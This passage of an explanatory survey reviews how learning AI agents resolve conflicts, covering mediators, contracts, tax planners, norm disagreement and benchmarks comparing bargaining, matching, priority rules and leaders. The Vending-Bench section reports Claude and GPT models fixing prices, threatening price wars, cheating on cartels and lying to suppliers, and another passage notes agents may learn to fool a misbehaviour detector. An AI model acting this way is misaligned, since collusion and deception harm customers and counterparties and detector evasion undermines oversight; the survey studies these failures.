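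Suppose an action leaves A worse off by 1 and B better off by 2, and the weight is 0.5. If A's past advantages add up to 2, the score is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so A learns to help. If they add up to −2, the score is −3, so A learns to refuse. The formula builds reciprocity into training without requiring A to predict B's next learning step. Duque and colleagues reported that agents trained this way cooperated and were hard to exploit in several games, including a negotiation and a shared orchard.

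### Learned mediators and contracts

Third parties can change which actions are worthwhile for independent learners. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained a mediator that the agents could delegate to, alongside the agents themselves. As mentioned earlier, when the mediator sacrificed one agent, it drove that agent away.

To fix this, they trained the mediator to maximise the total payoff under constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent. Training penalised the mediator more heavily whenever it violated a constraint, so it had to accept a lower total to keep the agents participating. In the disk example, a mediator that always made A cooperate while B defected would give B 3 and A nothing. The constraint rules this plan out because A gets at least 1 by defecting on its own.

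In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents learn to use contracts. One agent proposes payments that depend on what the agents do, and the contract binds them if the others accept. The researchers proved that if everyone can observe the full state of the game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the agents the highest possible total payoff.

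Learning agents came close to the highest total reward in simple dilemmas and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division, because the proposer can still demand most of the gain.

The requirement that every agent can observe the state also matters, because more training would not remove the loss that Huang and colleagues attribute to incomplete contracts.

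### Managers and planners

A hierarchy can avoid a conflict of interest by changing what the subordinates are rewarded for. In *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) rewarded a manager for the team's results and its workers for reaching goals the manager set. When the manager had a suitable set of goals to choose from, these teams did better than teams whose agents all received the same team reward, especially as the teams grew. A worker with its own goal can more easily learn whether its action helped. But the method requires control of every worker's reward, so it does not suit agents with separate principals.

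Another approach is to train agents centrally and then let them act separately. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is. During training, the critics received every agent's observations and actions. This reduces the instability described earlier, because a change in B's behaviour no longer looks like an unexplained change in A's environment. After training, the agents acted on their own observations without the critics.

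*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) applies central training to teams with one shared goal. It learns a score for each agent's actions and combines the scores so that raising one agent's score never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick its own highest-scoring action, and these choices together give the highest team score. The combination can't fully represent cases where one agent's best choice depends on another's. For example, if two agents have to use different machines, neither machine is better for the first agent until the second has chosen. The method also offers no way to divide benefits between agents with different goals.

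A superior can change the rules agents face while leaving them their own goals. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a tax planner alongside agents that gathered materials, traded and built houses. The agents had different skills and kept their income after tax. The planner set tax rates for different income brackets and returned the revenue to the agents in equal shares. Its score combined productivity with equality.

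In the original experiments, the learned policy scored 16% better than a tax formula based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work. The agents adapted by changing when they earned their income. For example, a planner might take 40% of the first 10 units earned each year and 10% of the rest. An agent that earns 10 in each of two years then pays 8 in total, but one that earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 5.

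The planner had to respond to this while the agents were still learning to respond to its taxes. To make training more stable, the researchers first trained the agents without taxes and then phased the taxes in. A company could do the same in a simulation before changing its own rules, but real agents could find loopholes that the simulated ones missed.

### When agents learn different ideas of fairness

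Agents trained together can settle on a shared idea of fairness, but agents from different developers may have incompatible ones. *Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem in games with several cooperative outcomes, where the agents disagreed about which was best. Some agents had learned to favour the highest total payoff and others a more equal division.

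Agents usually cooperated with partners that had learned the same norm, but cooperation often failed in cross-play with partners that had learned a different one. Some agents had learned a form of tit-for-tat, so they treated the other norm as defection and punished it, even though both agents had learned to cooperate.

The same thing could happen in the earlier game, where each agent names the machine-hours it wants and both get nothing if their requests total more than ten. If A has learned to maximise total value and B has learned to divide time equally, A asks for 6 hours and B for 5, so they exceed the limit by one hour and get nothing. If the norms are swapped, A asks for 5 and B for 4, which leaves one hour unused.

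Stastny and colleagues then trained agents that could switch between several acceptable norms, and these cooperated much more often. However, an agent that accepts more norms is easier to exploit, because the other agent can insist on whichever of those norms favours it. An agent that accepts only its own norm is safer but fails with more partners. The researchers concluded that norm-switching cannot remove this trade-off. Principals could avoid some failures by agreeing on a norm before their agents meet, but they would then have to bargain over the norm.

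### Training language-model agents in social dilemmas

Language models start with more knowledge of cooperation than the small networks in these earlier experiments, but training for reward can still make them defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to play social dilemmas against each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models opportunistic, and they could exploit even advanced commercial models. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment achieved higher joint payoffs and resisted greedy opponents. In one of the games, agents had to exchange information in ordinary language to do well.

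Training to improve reasoning may have a similar effect, even when the tasks are not social dilemmas. *CoopEval* cites findings that reasoning models are more likely to free-ride. But in its own one-shot dilemmas, recent models defected with or without reasoning, so reasoning can't fully explain the defection.

Developers can also reward behaviour they consider moral. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalised defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and another was the sum of both players' payoffs. This training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned, and some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games.

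Caring about the group helps in some conflicts but can hurt in others. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that prosocial learners do better in stag hunts, where hunters share a large prize only if they all take the risk of cooperating. They also cite a proof that altruism can make outcomes worse in some congestion games, where agents slow one another down by choosing the same route. Which route is cooperative in such a game depends on where the others go.

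### Cartels among learning sellers

Independent learners sometimes cooperate. According to research quoted in Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture*, pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to cooperation. Unlike players in a one-shot dilemma, these algorithms could respond to earlier prices, and they had a very long time to learn. Preventing threats may not be enough to stop such pricing, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) showed that high prices can arise even when the sellers' algorithms contain none.

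Language-model agents have formed cartels more openly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. The agents can email each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest products, so sellers have a strong reason to agree on prices.

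According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 partly explains this. Anthropic had trained one of these models, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

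Andon Labs' own account contradicts Anderson's claim that the cartels, threats and other misconduct then disappeared. The company found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, if less often than its predecessors. In one run, an agent raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". Opus 4.8 agents also frequently threatened a price war against rivals that abandoned an agreed price. When they refused to collude, they seemed to do so more from fear of punishment in the simulation than on ethical grounds.

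Removing the training also seems to have made the model easier to exploit. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest ones about twice as much. Anthropic attributes the poorer business results to greater vulnerability to scams and weaker negotiating. Memory may also have contributed, since Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 earned much more at a lower reasoning setting, though still less than Opus 4.7.

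The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the removed training. Later models also varied in how often they colluded. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion in five arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

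A cartel also has to stop its members from cheating. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5.5 made $9,235 on average, against $11,182 for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. A developer that tests only for cartels could therefore miss other ways agents take advantage of those they deal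 with.

Anderson warns that if developers reward each agent for its contribution relative to its teammates', agents may claim undeserved credit or hide their work so that others can't build on it. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others, and agents trained to cooperate may collude against people outside the group.

### Which guarantees survive learning

The disk example shows why some procedures withstand learning better than others. In the table, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that A and B cooperate, except in the last row, where they are the probabilities that A and B delegate to the mediator instead of defecting.

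| Rule | A's average payoff | Effect on A of raising *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2*q* − *p* | −1 |
| Binding fine of 2 for defecting | 1 + *p* | +1 |
| Delegated mediator | 1 + *pq* | +*q* |

The fine makes cooperation A's better choice whatever B does, so A will learn to cooperate even while B's behaviour keeps changing. This assumes the contract is already in force. Agents may still fail to learn which contracts to sign.

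A has a reason to delegate to the mediator only if B sometimes delegates too, so if both always defect, neither learns anything useful by trying the mediator alone. An operator could start the learning by having agents occasionally delegate at random. Reciprocity is less reliable, because A gains by cooperating only if B already rewards cooperation, and an independent B has no immediate reason to reward it.

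Similarly, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that simple learning bidders often ended up with low, collusive bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. Even a second-price auction can give bidders weak feedback. If an hour is worth 10 to B and A bids 6, B gets the same profit from every bid above 6, so it may not learn to bid exactly 10 unless its rivals' bids vary.

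Some guarantees hold only on average. Over a long period, an agent using a no-regret algorithm does almost as well as it would have done by always taking the best single action. If the inspector and B had exactly opposite interests and both used such algorithms, their average rates of checking and lying would approach the equilibrium, even if the rates at any moment kept circling it. This would not help a principal who suffered serious harm on a single day. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning does not provide this guarantee.

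Even when a good equilibrium provably exists, agents may not find it, or may not keep to it with new partners. Agents that behave well in training may also behave badly after the rules, rewards or opponents change, so an operator would have to repeat cross-play tests after each major update.

A technical limit, such as a spending cap built into an account, holds however well an agent learns to negotiate, although the agent may learn to split a purchase in two to stay under it. Monitoring is less reliable if the agents' rewards depend on passing it. As Anderson points out, when bad behaviour earns a high reward, adding a language model to detect and penalise it may teach agents to behave badly in ways the detector misses.

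## Negotiation, arbitration and hierarchy tested on the same problems

Most experiments so far tested one kind of procedure, each with its own agents, tasks and scores. To learn which procedure works better, researchers must keep the agents and the problem the same and change only the procedure. A few studies have done this, nearly all in 2026.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

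*CoopEval* put six language models through the same four social dilemmas under different procedures. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and the others were:

- Traveller's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both get the lower one, plus $2 for the seller who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each seller wants to undercut the other, so the price falls to $2.
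- Trust game: one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- Public goods game: three players decide whether to pay into a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each unit a player pays in returns only half a unit to that player.

The benchmark's main theorem covers any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Under repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts, the players can reach the better outcome in an equilibrium without empty threats. For reputation, this again requires the fuller history.

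The proof extends the grim trigger rule to other games. When a game is repeated, the same comparison of a one-time gain with later losses shows how likely another round must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The minimum chance is 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. The experiments used a chance of 0.8, so cooperation was a possible equilibrium in all four games. Everybody defecting and rejecting every contract was also a possible equilibrium, and the theorem can't predict which of the two the agents will choose.

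The models made more than 50,000 decisions, with instructions to maximise their own points. Scores again run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Procedure | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | −0.132 | 0.143 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | 0.089 | 0.315 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
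| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.496 | 0.650 |
| Delegated mediation | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.868 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.450 | 1.138 |

Contracts did best on average, but the error margin for mediation overlaps with those for repetition and contracts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order also differs between models. GPT-4o, the weakest model, did best under repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.863 under mediation but only 0.557 under contracts, where it was sometimes too generous. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored above 1 under contracts, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between agents. How a principal's own model does under a procedure therefore matters as well as the average.

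The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more, so that at each step a model's share of the population grew in line with its payoff. Without a procedure, this drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a procedure, it drove out the models that used the procedure badly, and the average rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. These figures describe a population after selection, so an operator whose platform admits any agent should expect results closer to those in the table.

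Tewolde, one of the researchers, cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the benchmark compares "specific implementations, not entire mechanism families". The reputation systems, for example, showed agents a list of past actions without an agreed way to judge them. Shortening the list improved the results, and so did lowering the chance of another round, although that should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The models may therefore have had more trouble interpreting the records than seeing why reputation mattered, and a simple rating could work better. Mediation and contracts had an advantage because the agents voted on proposals and needed only one good proposal.

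### Bargaining, a mediator and a formula on one power grid

CoopEval did not test ordinary bargaining or control by a superior. The power-grid simulation by Poudel and colleagues compared direct bargaining with two more structured procedures. In one, a language model mediated by proposing compromises. In the other, the compromises came from a fixed formula, the weighted average described earlier, in which an agent's weight grows as it moves towards the last average and doubles if it moves halfway there.

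The formula has a weakness that the experiment could not reveal. If an agent asks for exactly the last average, its weight becomes infinite and the procedure stops at that average. In the earlier machine-hours example, A could end the talks at 5.5 hours by asking for exactly that. If A had opened with 10 hours instead of 8, it could have ended them at 6.5 before B could respond. The experiment's instructions told agents to open with the settings that were really best for them, so none of them tried this.

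Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each procedure with two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. A score of 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst:

| Procedure | Cost agent | Reserve agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Midpoint of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

All three procedures did better than the midpoint because the agents had different priorities. The cost agent gave up most of its diesel generation and kept some battery discharge, which was a higher priority for it.

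The researchers conclude that more structure makes the results fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the agents was the same with bargaining and the formula, and larger with the mediator. Both agents also did better with bargaining than with the formula.

The claim about fairness rests on the individual trials instead. If one agent scores 0.9 and the other 0.3 in one trial, and the scores are reversed in the next, both average 0.6 although neither trial was fair. Poudel and colleagues found that bargaining varied more from trial to trial and usually produced less equal results. This matters for a single important decision, but two agents that negotiate every hour may prefer bargaining because they can make up for a bad result later.

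The study covers one hour of synthetic data, and its agents had a tool that calculated sensible concessions for them. It therefore can't show how the procedures would compare if agents lied or had to work out their own offers.

### Free negotiation and central matching

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared negotiation with central rules on a different problem. Five applicants and five employers, or students and schools, each had a ranking of the other side and had to pair up. In the free market, the two sides talked for up to 30 rounds, and applicants could apply to employers, which then accepted or refused them.

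The central rules included deferred acceptance, in which each applicant first applies to its top choice. Each employer holds on to the applicant it likes best and turns away the rest, who apply to their next choices. No match is final until the applications stop. Another central rule, random serial dictatorship, is a fixed priority rule that ranks the applicants at random and lets each in turn take its favourite remaining employer.

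A set of matches is stable if no applicant and employer would both rather have each other. The researchers ran every procedure 100 times in each of 30 settings. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every setting. When a program chose at random who talked to whom, negotiation produced them no more than 60% of the time in any setting.

The protocol accounts for part of this difference. When applicants could choose whom to approach, negotiation did much better, and in three settings it produced stable matches at least 99% of the time. In most other settings, deferred acceptance still did significantly better.

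Random serial dictatorship was at least 99% efficient in every setting, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random partners. Efficiency here means that no applicant could do better without another doing worse, so the measure favours a rule that doesn't use employers' preferences. Many of the matches made by random serial dictatorship were unstable.

The central rules also depend on honest reports. One of them, top trading cycles, always produces an efficient match if applicants give their true rankings, and no applicant can gain by lying. Yet its matches were efficient less than half the time in some job markets, so the agents must have misreported their rankings. Every agent knew everyone else's preferences, so the study left out the private information that makes bargaining hard.

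### Fixed priority and its alternatives

A fixed order of priority is quick, but it doesn't account for how much each agent loses by giving way. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both want G. If the lower-numbered robot has priority, robot 1 gets G and robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 gets G instead, both robots finish within 5 steps.

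*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) compared this priority rule with one that let the robots decide. Each robot ran its own copy of the same model, and the robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When several wanted the same goal, each named the robot that should have it without talking to the others. If they disagreed, they waited a step and tried once more. If they disagreed again, a random draw decided.

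The researchers ran seven small models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. The table shows five of the models. For each, the priority rule started from the same rankings of goals:

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps to finish, priority rule | Steps to finish, robots decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
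| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible average was 13.17 steps. All seven models finished sooner on average when the robots decided, and the number of unfinished trials fell from 37 to 9 out of 3,500. However, Llama 3.2 3B found the best assignment slightly less often.

The robots had a common interest in finishing early, and their instructions included the payoff from each choice of winner. A program could use the same information to pick the winner with the highest payoff, and every robot running it would pick the same one. The study therefore shows that a priority rule should take these payoffs into account, but not that this requires a language model. The study also didn't include robots with rival owners.

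Sometimes any tie-break is good enough. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, gave scripted agents several rules for settling clashing moves. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, the share that reached their goals in time was:

| Rule | Agents that finished |
|---|---|
| Reject every clashing move | 31.25% |
| Fixed priority | 91.67% |
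| Random priority | 90.28% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% |
| Carry out moves one at a time | 89.58% |

Each figure comes from only 24 runs, so the differences among the last four rules mean little. An operator could choose random or rotating priority to avoid always favouring the same agent, probably without losing much speed. None of these rules guarantees the best result. Fixed and random priority each allowed fewer than the maximum number of moves in 6 of 120 random situations.

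### Leaders who advise and leaders who take

Two studies added a leader to a group that shared a renewable resource, and they reached opposite results. In Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, the leader wrote a policy and reported on the harvest but could not control how much anyone took. Compared with groups without a leader, groups that elected one harvested 55.4% more in total, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. With eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be honest, the results were:

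| Leader | Total harvest | Groups whose resource lasted all six cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 63% |
| Fixed, told to value the group as well as itself | 221 | 90% |
| Fixed, told to outdo the others | 101 | 0% |

Elections beat fixed leadership on average because voters mostly rejected competitive candidates. But a fixed leader that valued the group did better than an elected one in this test, so an operator that can identify a good leader may do better to appoint it than to hold an election. Some of the benefit of having a leader may come from the leaders' instructions, since no one in the leaderless groups was told to care about the group.

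Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, instead gave one of four agents more power over the resource. A boss moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same limit on how much it could take. A king also moved last and could take everything that was left. In one version, the king could lie to the others about how much of the resource there was. Averaged over six models, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs when the agents had equal power, 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a king that could lie.

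The studies used different rules and mostly different models, so they can't show exactly why one kind of leader helped and the other caused harm. Borah's leaders could use their power to take more for themselves, and those that took a larger share tended to exhaust the resource sooner. An operator should probably not let an orchestrator compete for the resource it allocates.

### The procedures on ten machine-hours

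The running example allows a wider comparison than any of these experiments, but it relies on theory. A values each hour at 6, while B values its first four hours at 10 each and the rest at 2 each. In the table, a result is fair if each agent gets at least half of what the whole machine is worth to it. That means at least 30 for A and 26 for B.

| Procedure | Value to A, B | Total | Fair? | Is honesty best? | Information needed |
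|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30, 42 | 72 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bargaining by Zeuthen's rule | 36, 40 | 76 | Yes | No | Both agents' values |
| Trusting arbiter, both honest | 36, 40 | 76 | Yes | No | Both agents' reports |
| Trusting arbiter, A lies | 60, 0 | 60 | No | No | Both agents' reports |
| Final-offer arbitration, A wins | 43.5, 27.5 | 71 | Yes | No | The arbiter's own view of a good split |
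| Final-offer arbitration, B wins | 28.5, 42.5 | 71 | No | No | The arbiter's own view of a good split |
| VCG | 24, 16 | 76, with 36 going to the operator | No | Yes | Both agents' reports |
| Fixed priority, A first | 60, 0 | 60 | No | Yes | An order of rank |
| Fixed priority, B first | 0, 52 | 52 | No | Yes | An order of rank |
| Orchestrator that checks claims | 36, 40 | 76 | Yes | Yes, if it checks often enough | The agents' records |

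The figures for final-offer arbitration use the earlier model, in which the arbiter is expected to favour 6 hours for A and the agents care only about hours. The table leaves out contracts and delegated mediators because they mainly stop agents from breaking a settlement, however it divides the hours.

An orchestrator that checks claims looks best, but it needs authority over both agents and access to their records, so it is rarely an option when the agents have separate principals. Bargaining reaches the same division without a superior, but only if each agent knows the other's values and neither lies about its own. VCG needs neither condition, but both agents would prefer an equal split to paying for their hours.

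The procedures also differ in speed and in whether agents can refuse. An equal split or a fixed priority takes effect immediately, while bargaining took five rounds in the example. Agents can walk away from bargaining or stay out of an auction, but an arbiter or orchestrator may impose a result that leaves an agent with nothing.

### Matching the procedure to the conflict

Janz and colleagues suggest choosing a procedure by the type of conflict. Their advice for computer networks, somewhat simplified, is:

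| Conflict | Suitable procedures |
|---|---|
| Two demands that no plan can satisfy together | Priority, or refusing a request and renegotiating it |
| A trade-off between goals | Negotiation, argument, or choosing the plan with the best weighted score |
| Competition for a limited resource | Markets, fixed shares, or priority queues |
| Actions whose order matters | Checks before acting, taking turns, or priority |
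| Actions whose side effects interfere | Tests in a simulation, joint planning, or checks afterwards |
| A goal against a fixed rule | Giving one precedence, or turning the rule into a goal that agents can negotiate over |

Markets suit competition for resources but work badly when agents disagree about which goals to pursue. In the dispute over the backend, an auction could have picked a language, but it would not have settled which user was entitled to choose. The draft recommends deciding a conflict where the relevant information already is. A company that runs one network can settle conflicts within it centrally, while conflicts between separate companies should be handled with lighter procedures.

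Janz and colleagues also advise against relying on a single procedure. Their default design works in this order:

1. Set limits that rule out unsafe or unauthorised actions before any agent can propose them.
2. Use a decision procedure that suits the conflict to choose among the remaining actions.
3. Test the chosen actions in a simulation of the network, if there is time.
4. Check the effects afterwards. If something has gone wrong, return to the last settings that worked and alert a person.

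The draft illustrates this with a network that reserves capacity for different services. One program raises the capacity of an urgent service, and a radio controller takes capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second. Another controller needs seconds or minutes to adjust the routes, but a fourth program is already admitting new users. The neighbouring service briefly becomes too slow. Each program has acted correctly, so checking their requests one by one would not reveal the problem. A simulation might reveal it, and minimum service levels would rule out some harmful plans from the start.

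This combination covers weaknesses that each part has alone. Bargaining can't catch a side effect that neither agent knows about, and simulation can't choose between two safe plans that favour different agents. But the draft reports no experiment that tests the design or its table of procedures. It also doesn't explain how to resolve conflicts between the procedures, such as an auction awarding one agent time that a priority rule had reserved for another.

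### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compares bargaining, an arbiter, an auction and an orchestrator on the same problem with the same self-interested agents. The studies with leaders had no auctions, for example, and CoopEval had no orchestrator. The studies also don't test the procedures against agents built to exploit them. Tewolde lists deception, collusion against outsiders and the exploitation of weaker agents among the open questions.

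The overhead of each procedure is also hard to compare. A procedure that raises the total by 5% may not be worthwhile if it needs ten times as many messages, but the studies don't report both figures for every procedure. Most also restart each trial from the same point, so agents can't learn over several months which arbiter to mislead or which rival gives in.

Such a comparison also needs enough real conflicts. Chen and colleagues replayed the moves from 30 earlier simulations with language-model agents under all five of their rules. In the part they could check, the agents made 5,379 proposals but never competed for the same free space, so every rule gave the same result. Researchers will probably have to create conflicts deliberately, as Anthropic did with the backend, and measure separately how often they arise in ordinary use.
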